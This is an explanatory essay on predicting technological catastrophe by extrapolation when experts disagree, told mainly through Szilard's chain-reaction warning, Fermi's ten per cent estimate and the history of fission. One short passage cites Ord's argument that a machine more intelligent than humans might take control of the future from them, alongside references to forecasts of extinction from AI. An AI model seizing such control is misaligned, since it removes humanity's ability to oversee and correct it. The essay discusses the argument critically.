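# Predicting technological catastrophe by extrapolation when most experts disagree

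## What does it mean to predict a catastrophe by extrapolation?

Extrapolation means using facts or laws established under observed conditions to infer what will happen under conditions nobody has yet observed. Someone predicts a technological catastrophe this way when accepted facts seem to lead to a disaster that most specialists think unlikely. The most cited case dates from early 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard had just learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron, a process called fission. He reasoned that the splitting might release more neutrons, that these might split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and that somebody might use this to make a bomb. Enrico Fermi, a more eminent physicist, put the chance at ten per cent. Within four years, Fermi had produced a chain reaction in Chicago.

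A person who gives such a warning may be claiming that it deserves investigation, precaution, or a high credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) even though the experts disagree. The differences between these claims, which people often confuse, are quite clear in Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*.

Of the possible responses to a prediction, investigating it requires the least evidence. Szilard wanted to know whether uranium gives off fast neutrons when it splits. The experiment needed a block of beryllium, a gram of radium and some equipment that Columbia University already had. He asked wealthy friends for money to rent the radium, and they wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, though its purpose was to find out. A less wealthy friend lent him $2,000, and on 3 March 1939 he and his colleague Walter Zinn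 saw the neutrons in one afternoon. At that cost, the test was worth doing even with a one in ten chance of finding them, and probably with one in a hundred.

Taking precautions usually demands more than making a prediction, and the case for them depends on the size of the stake as well as the probability. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". A month before the experiment, Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists keep any such results out of print. Fermi opposed secrecy but agreed for a time to abide by the majority, so he accepted the precaution without sharing Szilard's confidence in the chain reaction. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the chain reaction would happen and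 preparing for it. But assuming something for safety's sake doesn't require believing it probable, just as people fasten seat belts without expecting a crash. Taken to its extreme, this argument becomes Pascalian reasoning, named after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God, which lets a very large stake outweigh a probability far smaller than Fermi's ten per cent.

A bomb is no more likely to work because it would be terrible, so the stakes do not support a claim to high credence. Someone who holds that a disaster will probably happen, and that the doubting specialists are mistaken, needs reason to think both that the argument is sound and that people who know the field better have missed something. This is the hardest of the claims to establish, and it is the one the writers who have revived the story disagree about.

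Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) that accepted physics gave Fermi no reason to put the chance as low as ten per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord retells the episode in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, list it among the book's surprising facts, next to Wilbur Wright's guess, two years before he flew, that flight was at least fifty years off. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) forecasts human extinction from AI, discuss the episode in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the book's website. They conclude that a person can sometimes see before everyone else that a technology is possible and that the world is in for drastic change. They explicitly do not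 conclude that every remote possibility deserves worry.

### Trends, laws and analogies

How good the grounds are depends partly on the kind of extrapolation. The simplest kind extends a measured trend. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them. If N is the population and t the year, the curve is

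N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

and it matched the estimates to within about 7 per cent. As t approaches 2026.87 the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. They gave the date an error of five and a half years either way. The exact day in their title, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. They thought themselves well placed to extrapolate, since they had to go only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. The curve did in fact give fairly accurate figures until about 1993, when it began to fail because people were choosing to have fewer children. For 2020 it gives roughly 27 billion; the world has only since passed 8 billion. Nobody could have thought that the population would really become infinite, so the trend had to break somewhere,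 and two thousand years of data gave no hint of where.

A second kind of extrapolation applies a known law or mechanism to new conditions. When Szilard heard of fission he realized, by his own account, that the fragments "must emit neutrons", because they were too heavy for their electric charge. Heavy nuclei hold more neutrons per proton than medium-weight ones do, so when a uranium nucleus splits into two medium-weight pieces, the pieces have excess neutrons. Szilard inferred this from the physics of stable nuclei, which his colleagues also accepted, rather than from a curve. Yudkowsky calls the result of such reasoning the default projection, meaning what accepted knowledge implies in the absence of new facts.

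The mechanism did not establish whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Experiments in March 1939 showed that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Default projections also change. In December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he could not make the process work with the elements he had tried. He learned of fission before the letter arrived.

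An argument by analogy relies on a past case that someone thinks is similar, rather than on a curve or a law. Ord gave an example in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues. Humans control their own future, and orangutans do not, because of humans' unique cognitive abilities, so a machine more intelligent than humans might take that control from them. The strength of this argument depends on whether the two cases are alike in the respect that matters. One clear difference is that orangutans played no part in designing humans.

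Real arguments often mix these kinds. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a mechanism of sorts, that people multiply faster as their numbers grow because they can communicate and form coalitions. But this was a hypothesis, and they checked it against the same population figures from which they derived the curve. Szilard's colleagues, by contrast, had accepted his premises for other reasons before he drew any conclusion from them.

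### Credence and evidence

Credences let people state a disagreement exactly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 per cent confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their credences imply, so that about one in ten of the many events they give a 10 per cent chance occur. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, and a person who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe may have made only one.

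Evidence should shift a credence according to Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has 7 chances in 12. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those held before the evidence arrives and the posterior odds those held after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

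Mortality figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) give a worked example. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, some 2.4 million died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American would die that year were about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57 per cent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 per cent of survivors, so learning that the person was that old gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. The odds of death rise to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8 per cent. The evidence is strong, but death remains improbable because it was so improbable to begin with. Ignoring that initial probability is the base-rate fallacy.

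Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior odds. Two people can agree on every likelihood ratio and still reach very different conclusions because they started with different priors, and Bayesians themselves disagree about what makes a prior reasonable. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally coherent, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. There is a table to consult for American deaths but none for a catastrophe that has never happened, and much of the disagreement over any particular warning is about which prior to start with.

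A forecast can start from the record of similar cases. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year's work, the members privately estimated that the rest would take around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The book took eight years. The two-year estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the particular features of the case. The expert's answer about comparable teams gave an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The comparable teams were the reference class, and the 40 per cent was a base rate, the share of a reference class that had a given outcome.

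Kahneman admits that the outside view was accurate in this case by luck. He defends it on general grounds, provided that the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. That choice is easy for textbook teams but harder for Szilard's chain reaction. A critic could have grouped it with amazing new energy sources, or grouped Szilard himself with people who think the fate of the world depends on them. Yudkowsky objects to both classes. A friendlier judge might have grouped the chain reaction with deductions that good physicists had made from accepted theory. The base rate of success would presumably have differed greatly between these classes.

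The inside view has its own weakness, model uncertainty, which is the chance that the argument or calculation behind a probability is wrong. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the heat might ignite the hydrogen in water. They thought it unlikely, but many worried that their calculations had missed something. Warnings of disaster can contain errors too. If an argument makes disaster 99 per cent certain, but there is a one in five chance that the argument contains an error, it supports a probability well below 99 per cent.

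### Why a specialist doubts

Model uncertainty is one reason to listen to people who disagree. To defer is to move one's credence towards that of people one thinks are better placed to judge, and how far to move depends on the reasons for their doubt. In Szilard's account of 1939, the physicists around him were in very different positions.

Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson had tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons down, and found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. They were inclined to conclude that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek pointed out that the water absorbed neutrons too. To cut that loss they would have to use less water, and with less water the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. This objection was specific and anyone competent could check it, but it ruled out only one route to a chain reaction. Szilard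 dropped water on the spot and turned to graphite, which looked very promising when he did the calculations in July.

Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and, so far as Szilard records, gave no calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares wonder whether he meant only that most big ideas fail. If so, he was taking an outside view without stating the reference class. Such a doubt can be reasonable, since most bold claims fail. But it counts for less once the person making the claim has produced an argument that most bold claims lack, and a critic who wants to press the doubt further has to say what is wrong with that argument.

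Other specialists have never studied the question. Albert Einstein first heard that a chain reaction was possible when Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited him on Long Island in the summer of 1939, and he quickly saw the implications. If someone had polled leading physicists that spring, Einstein would have had no opinion on chain reactions, and a careless reader of the results could have counted him as a doubter.

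By Bayes' rule, specialists' doubt should lower a person's credence in a disaster only if they are more likely to doubt a false warning than a true one. Suppose someone's own reasoning gives odds of 4 to 1 that a disaster will happen, a credence of 0.8. If the specialists are three times as likely to doubt a false warning as a true one, their doubt has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers the odds to 4 to 3 and the credence to about 0.57. If they have not looked into the matter and would dismiss a true warning as readily as a false one, the ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.8. These figures are illustrative, and in a real dispute people also disagree about the likelihood ratio.

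## What did Szilard predict, and why did leading physicists doubt him?

Szilard's 1939 warning began in 1933 as a guess about a kind of atom that nobody had found. People had argued about atomic energy for about thirty years before then, a history that Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace in *Nuclear Fission*. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps needed only a detonator. In 1914 H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free*. By the 1920s physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear reaction by comparing the weights of the atoms before and after it, since the missing mass turns into energy. The amounts were enormous, but physicists knew of no way to start such reactions on a useful scale without using more energy than they got back.

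### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Nature* summarized him as warning people who looked to atoms for power that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The *New York Times* version, which Badash and colleagues quote, limited the remark to anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. Without that qualification, *Nature*'s summary reads as a claim that atomic power would never be possible.

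Rutherford had beams of protons to work with. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his Cambridge laboratory, had fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt), but almost all the protons missed. Rutherford later put the rate at one success for every hundred million protons. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the machine uses about six million times as much energy as it releases. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in this context, and I agree that it was reasonable for proton beams.

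Rutherford sometimes went further. His biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as saying that atomic energy had no commercial value and that "we are not likely ever" to control it well enough to give it any. Yet in January 1936 he told an audience that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. A chain reaction meets that condition because it produces its own neutrons.

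The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, has suggested that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon that he privately foresaw. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people lived at peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, to say that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the nation's defence. But in a 1922 letter he told an old friend not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old, and said that he slept "quite soundly at nights". He also pointed out the promise of neutrons in a public lecture, which would be odd if he were hiding the danger. He may have thought atomic energy unlikely and worried about it now and then.

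When reporters asked American scientists about the speech, Rabi was among those who agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits. Six years later, he told Fermi that a ten per cent chance was not remote. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure whether the effort would ultimately succeed but thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

### One neutron in, two out

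Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), he recalled thinking about it as he walked and stopping for a red light on Southampton Row. As the light changed, it occurred to him that some element might emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. If so, a large enough mass of that element would keep a reaction going without a beam. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. Because it has no electric charge, nuclei do not repel it, and a slow neutron can enter a nucleus that a slow proton could not.

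According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard visited Rutherford with a scheme in which helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew that each step rarely succeeded, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". This may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, though he said he had already thought of them.

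Whether a chain reaction grows or dies depends on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting that cause another. One splitting leads to k splittings in the next generation and kⁿ after n generations. With k = 2, there are 1,024 splittings in the tenth generation, more than a million in the twentieth and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in the eightieth, for a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁴, nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. With k = 0.9, a hundred splittings dwindle to 35 after ten generations and to less than one after fifty. Even with k = 1.01, the number of splittings doubles about every seventy generations.

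Even if each splitting releases two neutrons, k can be below 2, because some neutrons escape through the surface and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A smaller share of neutrons escapes from a larger block, because doubling its dimensions multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. Szilard believed he was the first to develop this concept.

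Szilard's reasoning in 1933 was sound, but it depended on his supposition that some element would release more neutrons than it absorbed. He already knew that neutrons could enter nuclei. The Russian theorist Lev Landau also saw what such a reaction would make possible. When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that if someone found a neutron reaction that released secondary neutrons, "one is all set".

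### The wrong elements

Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to split into two helium nuclei and a neutron, and he supposed that a passing neutron could trigger this. The inference was reasonable, but the published mass of helium was wrong. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error, and beryllium turned out to be stable.

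In the spring of 1934 Szilard began applying for patents. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, called the main one "kind of a confused mess". In its leading example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one, and beryllium absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one. Nobody had observed a double neutron. Even if the scheme had worked, each reaction would have led to only one more, so the chain would not have grown. Each round would have released about 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with about 200 million from the fission of one uranium nucleus.

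Szilard also considered a version in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two ordinary ones. This chain would have grown exponentially, but Wellerstein calculates that each reaction absorbs about 1.7 million electronvolts, so the neutrons would soon be too slow to continue it. Szilard came closer to a workable chain reaction in a passage he removed from the final patent. It described chains of ordinary neutrons in elements heavy enough to release energy when they broke up, and gave uranium and thorium as examples. He chose these elements because they were radioactive, and he did not expect them to split in two.

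Wellerstein concludes that in 1934 or 1935 it was reasonable to dismiss the patent as too speculative and possibly wrong. One reader replied that double neutrons were a serious idea, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. Wellerstein agreed that they were a respectable speculation but thought it strange to seek a patent on processes that depended on them. He seems to be right about the patent, because its one essential requirement was an element with the right property, and Szilard had no evidence that one existed.

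The physicists Szilard approached at the time hardly discussed such objections. He remembered that G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett showed no enthusiasm when he raised the idea with them in London. Blackett told him that he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England", though the Russian government might pay for them. Szilard then decided to hire someone to do the boring work of testing all 92 elements in turn for extra neutrons. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 he needed. If the search had reached uranium, it might have found the neutrons four years before they were discovered.

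When Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, he spoke of "a small but real possibility", according to a history in Physics Today. He did not say in those years that a bomb was probable. In 1957 he explained that his conviction had been conditional: if a chain reaction could be made to work, it could set off violent explosions. *New report* (2015), a summary of research on his foresight from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, credits him with foreseeing the chain reaction, a bomb with thousands of times the force of any then in use, and the part such weapons might play in the war against Germany. Before 1939, though, he was right about the consequences but wrong about how they would come about.

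Szilard kept looking. Indium seemed promising because neutrons produced more radioactive forms of it than expected, but two weeks of experiments at Rochester, New York, showed that these forms could be explained without any splitting. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

### Fission

By then two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had found what he was looking for. Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934 and obtained several new radioactive substances. Most physicists thought these were elements heavier than uranium, because in every known reaction a heavy nucleus gained or lost only a particle or two. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found that a product they had thought was radium was chemically barium, which has little more than half the mass of uranium. They called their conclusion "a drastic step which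 goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics".

Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can set the drop wobbling until it stretches, and then the electric repulsion between its two ends pushes it apart. They calculated that each split should release about 200 million electronvolts, compared with several million for ordinary radioactive decay. On 13 January 1939 Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen. Fission was "totally unexpected", as Pearson (2015) remarks in *On the belated discovery of fission*, whereas physicists had predicted the neutrino and the Higgs boson long before anyone found them.

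Robert Oppenheimer's reaction at Berkeley shows how little existing theory had prepared physicists for fission. When Luis Alvarez told him of the discovery, Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, based on the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission on Alvarez's instruments. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

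Szilard made the same connection when Eugene Wigner told him of Hahn's result in January. His inference that the fragments must emit neutrons was strong but not conclusive, because a nucleus can also correct a surplus of neutrons by emitting electrons, which turns neutrons into protons. Fragments that did only this could not have sustained a chain reaction. Even if they did emit neutrons, nobody knew whether there would be enough. Szilard wrote to the banker Lewis Strauss on 25 January, in a letter that OSTI quotes, that fission might lead to large-scale energy and radioactive elements, "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". The next day he cabled London to keep the patent alive.

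Szilard was better prepared than anyone else, but others were thinking along the same lines. On the night of 25 January John Dunning's team at Columbia confirmed fission, and the next day Dunning wrote in his notebook that secondary neutrons would be "highly important", since they would make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. He added that he had considered this a main hope of releasing atomic energy since 1932–35. Fermi had also thought of neutron emission and talked about it in Washington.

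### "Nuts!" and ten per cent

Szilard meant to speak to Fermi at once, but a cold kept him in bed for a week or more. When he recovered, he asked Rabi to tell Fermi that research on fission ought to be kept secret, because fission very likely released neutrons, which might lead to a chain reaction and so to bombs. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why.

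Fermi answered that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him there was a remote possibility, ten per cent, that he might die, he would "get excited about it".

Fermi's ten per cent therefore covered two uncertain steps, that fission would release neutrons and that it would release enough of them for a chain reaction. According to Badash and colleagues, Fermi said "Nuts!" to the proposal for secrecy because he thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify breaking with the tradition of open science. In Szilard's telling, though, Rabi had raised both the secrecy and the physics with Fermi in one message, so "Nuts!" could have been about either or both.

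When his Copenhagen colleague Christian Møller suggested a chain reaction, Frisch concluded that fission could not release enough neutrons, because if it did, there would be no uranium deposits left in the ground. Rutherford had reassured a friend with much the same argument in 1922. The argument does show that the deposits people had found could not sustain a chain reaction, but it doesn't apply to purified uranium or to uranium arranged with a material that slows neutrons.

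### Counting the neutrons

Physicists settled the first of the two steps within weeks. The difficulty was telling neutrons that came from fission apart from those used to cause it. Szilard solved this by using a source of slow neutrons. In the summer of 1934, using radium borrowed from a London hospital, he and T. A. Chalmers had discovered that radium's radiation drives slow neutrons out of beryllium. Any fast neutrons that appeared when these struck uranium had to come from fission, and on 3 March 1939 Szilard and Zinn saw them. Fermi's experiment did not work well at first because his source emitted fast neutrons, but it succeeded once he borrowed Szilard's source. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team reported neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March.

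Early estimates of the number of neutrons released per fission were about 2 in New York and 3.5 in Paris. The correct figure is about 2.5. This number determines how many neutrons a reactor can lose and still sustain a chain reaction. At 2 neutrons per fission, half must cause another fission. At 2.5, two in five are enough, and at 3.5, fewer than one in three. Nobody yet knew whether any practical design could keep losses that low.

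The second step was harder. Fermi first tried to slow the neutrons with ordinary water, since slow neutrons split uranium more readily. After Placzek objected to water, Szilard switched to graphite, but Fermi kept looking for a better arrangement of water and uranium and laughed at Placzek's suggestion of using helium. That summer Fermi left for Michigan to study cosmic rays, which suggests that he was still not in a hurry.

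### Bohr and the rare isotope

Niels Bohr's doubt concerned the bomb. According to an essay in the science review Inference, Placzek, who was known for his scepticism, told him over breakfast at Princeton in February 1939 that his picture of fission must be nonsense. Uranium absorbs neutrons especially well at an energy of about 25 electronvolts, but experimenters saw no matching rise in fission. If both processes began with the same nucleus taking in a neutron, they should rise together. Bohr walked back to his office in agitation and, soon after arriving, announced that he understood everything.

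Bohr had realized that two kinds of uranium were responsible. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. He proposed that uranium-238 was absorbing neutrons and uranium-235 was splitting. When a neutron joins uranium-235, the new nucleus has an even number of neutrons, which bind more tightly. This releases more energy than when a neutron joins uranium-238, enough to distort the nucleus until it breaks. Bohr's collaborator John Wheeler bet Placzek $18.36 to one cent that Bohr was right, and experiments with separated uranium-235 confirmed it in 1940.

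The discovery seemed to Bohr to rule out a weapon. A block of natural uranium would waste too many neutrons on uranium-238, so a bomb would need nearly pure uranium-235. The two isotopes (forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons) are hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical and their masses differ by little more than one per cent. No one had separated more than minute quantities. At a discussion in Princeton that spring, Bohr said, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He never denied the physics, and at a meeting in Washington at the end of April he said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy the surroundings of a laboratory for many miles.

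Bohr was right about the scale. The wartime American project cost two billion dollars and separated uranium-235 at an industrial plant in Tennessee. But he had assumed that no country would make the effort, and he had not foreseen a second route to a bomb. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns in stages into plutonium, a new element that splits as uranium-235 does and that chemists can extract by ordinary means. Louis Turner suggested in 1940 that such an element would probably be highly fissionable.

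### What physicists thought in 1939

Szilard was not the only physicist who thought atomic bombs might be possible. Badash and colleagues found that anybody who read about science in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. In February Oppenheimer speculated in a letter that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound "might very well blow itself to hell". The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that fission meant that a bomb could destroy a city out to perhaps ten kilometres. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that enough uranium would react in under a ten-thousandth of a second, and described the result as an exceedingly violent explosion.

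The disagreement was over likelihood and timing. According to Badash and colleagues, most physicists thought a weapon was too distant to need much attention and would be built by the next generation, if at all. They doubted that anyone could isolate enough uranium-235 or bring it together fast enough. George Thomson in London gave a power source even odds and thought an explosive far less probable, but he believed that even the slimmer possibility had to be investigated. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, felt that a bomb could not be made. In 1983 Badash and colleagues sent questionnaires to 70 scientists who had been active in 1939, and 37 replied. One of them, Kenneth Bainbridge, recalled that people did not believe a weapon could be built but had to prove for themselves that it could not. The historians say that letters and notebooks from the time are better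 evidence than these recollections, which were collected more than forty years later.

Some of the published reasons for doubt were weak. In February *Science News Letter* discounted the peaceful uses of fission, arguing that most of the neutrons were lost, so making them took more energy than the fissions gave back. Rutherford had made the same argument about proton beams, but it fails if fission supplies its own neutrons. Some of the alarm was even less justified, as when William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote in May that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles across. Physicists who spent their time correcting such claims may have been slow to credit more careful ones.

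Szilard's own forecast was also fairly inaccurate. At the end of March he wrote to the physicist Victor Weisskopf that a uranium bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Frisch had by then moved to Birmingham, where his host was Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany. In early 1940 he began to doubt a confident review of fission he had recently written, and reconsidered the ways uranium might explode. In March he and Peierls wrote a secret paper for the British government, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. In it they considered a possibility they believed nobody had taken seriously, a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 split by fast neutrons.

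They accepted the sceptics' case against the bombs others had discussed. In ordinary uranium, uranium-238 would absorb too many of the neutrons. Mixing in water would help the reaction by slowing the neutrons, but each generation of fissions would then take about a ten-thousandth of a second. The material would burst apart before much of it had reacted, with a force not much greater than that of ordinary explosives. Pure uranium-235 needs nothing to slow the neutrons, and the time between generations falls to a few billionths of a second. At that rate eighty generations take less than a millionth of a second, so a good part of the energy is released before the material can fly apart.

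Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams, when others had been thinking in tons. According to a note added to their memorandum in 1994, the estimate was about 30 times too small. They had no measurements of how uranium-235 behaved with fast neutrons, and they assumed that each nucleus presented a target about three times its actual size. Neutrons therefore travel about three times farther between collisions than Frisch and Peierls supposed, so the critical sphere has to be three times as wide, which makes its mass 27 times as great.

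The conclusion held despite the mistake, because tens of kilograms would still fit in an aeroplane. The two men had written that their argument rested mostly on well-established facts, that the only uncertainty was the critical size, and that a small sample of separated uranium would settle it. They were less cautious about manufacture, judging the cost "certainly not prohibitive" and estimating that separating enough material would take several months at best. The first uranium bomb was ready more than five years later. Still, Badash and colleagues credit the memorandum with reviving a British effort that was in danger of lapsing and with encouraging the faltering American one.

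### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

Two months later, *Scientific American* published an article by Jean Harrington saying there was nothing to fear. Harrington, a writer for the magazine, had covered fission the previous October and discussed the possibility of weapons. *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940) recalled how physicists had begun to worry about the discovery. Anders Sandberg, who checked that the article was genuine before writing about it in *Don’t Worry*, quotes the question that had troubled people: "Wasn't there a dangerous possibility that the uranium would at last become explosive?" Harrington's answer was that the reaction runs down and stops "like an unwound clock" instead of building to a climax.

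Harrington was reporting a real experiment, in which Joliot's team in Paris put uranium oxide in a tank of ordinary water with a neutron source in the middle and counted the neutrons with and without the uranium. They found a multiplication factor below 1, so a reaction in that tank would die out. Modern annotations to Harrington's article explain that the hydrogen in the water absorbed too many neutrons, as Placzek had warned Szilard and Fermi the year before. Joliot's team had attached a caveat about the "particular conditions" of the test. The factor could be higher with very pure graphite or with heavy water, whose hydrogen carries an extra neutron and absorbs far fewer neutrons. The headline applied the result from this one arrangement to all arrangements.

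### The first reactor

In New York, Fermi had taken up graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons and absorbs few of them if it contains almost no impurities. He and his team built dozens of trial piles of graphite bricks and uranium, first at Columbia and then in Chicago, and had to obtain both materials at a purity nobody had reached before. They used natural uranium, so they did not need to separate isotopes. On 2 December 1942 the pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, and Fermi showed that he could start it, control it and shut it off.

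A slow-neutron pile of this kind is not a bomb, as Frisch and Peierls had explained. But Badash and colleagues write that it gave confidence that no law of nature was likely to prevent one. Reactors later produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard was there the day the pile first ran. He stayed until most people had left, then shook Fermi's hand and told him that it would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind".

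## Was Fermi wrong to give the chain reaction ten per cent?

Fermi gave a chain reaction a ten per cent chance and produced one less than four years later. That alone doesn't make his estimate a mistake, since events with a ten per cent chance do happen. To show that it was, a critic has to point to something Fermi knew in early 1939 that should have led him to a higher estimate. Yudkowsky tried to do this in 2013, but readers who replied online persuaded him to withdraw part of his argument.

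### The default projection

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky asked where Fermi got the ten per cent, and wrote that he knew of "no physical reason whatsoever" for so low a figure. Nobody had yet demonstrated a chain reaction, but he thought the default projection from accepted physics was that one was possible. He argued that learning in the 1930s that chain reactions were impossible would have meant learning some new physical fact, and that no such fact existed.

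He also suspected that some eminent scientists come to think it is their job to be sceptical, and that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply about pneumonia. In support he recalled, without giving a source, that Fermi had once said nuclear energy was fifty years off. But he admitted that Fermi was famous for his estimates and may have made a proper one on the spot. Szilard's account doesn't settle the matter.

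His advice about missing evidence is more useful. Physicists had known about fission for only a few weeks, so nobody would have produced a chain reaction yet, whether or not one was possible. The lack of a demonstration therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gave Fermi no reason to lower his credence. This is correct, but it doesn't establish what credence Fermi should have started with.

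Yudkowsky took his starting point from the default projection. A reader replied that his test works in both directions, because anyone who learned that a chain reaction was possible would also have learned new facts, such as how many neutrons uranium releases when it splits. The objection is stronger for the number of neutrons than for whether any are released. Szilard had good grounds for expecting some, but he could not have worked out from accepted physics whether to expect two and a half per fission or only one, which would have been too few for a chain reaction.

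### Stable matter and the luck of uranium-235

Another reader of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* revived the argument that had reassured Rutherford and Frisch, that nature would already have set off any possible chain reaction. A material that survives in the ground for billions of years but reacts once people arrange it properly would have to fall in a narrow band between ordinary matter and elements too unstable to last.

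Someone pointed out that fuel falls in such a band. Some materials don't burn, some combine with oxygen so readily that they don't occur pure in nature, and some burn only when there is enough of them in one place to sustain a fire. Yudkowsky added that natural bombs "went off a long time ago", and that engineers would search for materials that almost could explode on their own. He expected the elements to vary enough that at least one would be close to the threshold.

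The stability of uranium ore was poor evidence against a chain reaction. According to *Teaching About Nature's Nuclear Reactors*, Flügge speculated in 1939 that chain reactions might once have occurred in uranium deposits. In 1972 French scientists found that they had occurred at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, when uranium-235 made up more than 3 per cent of natural uranium.

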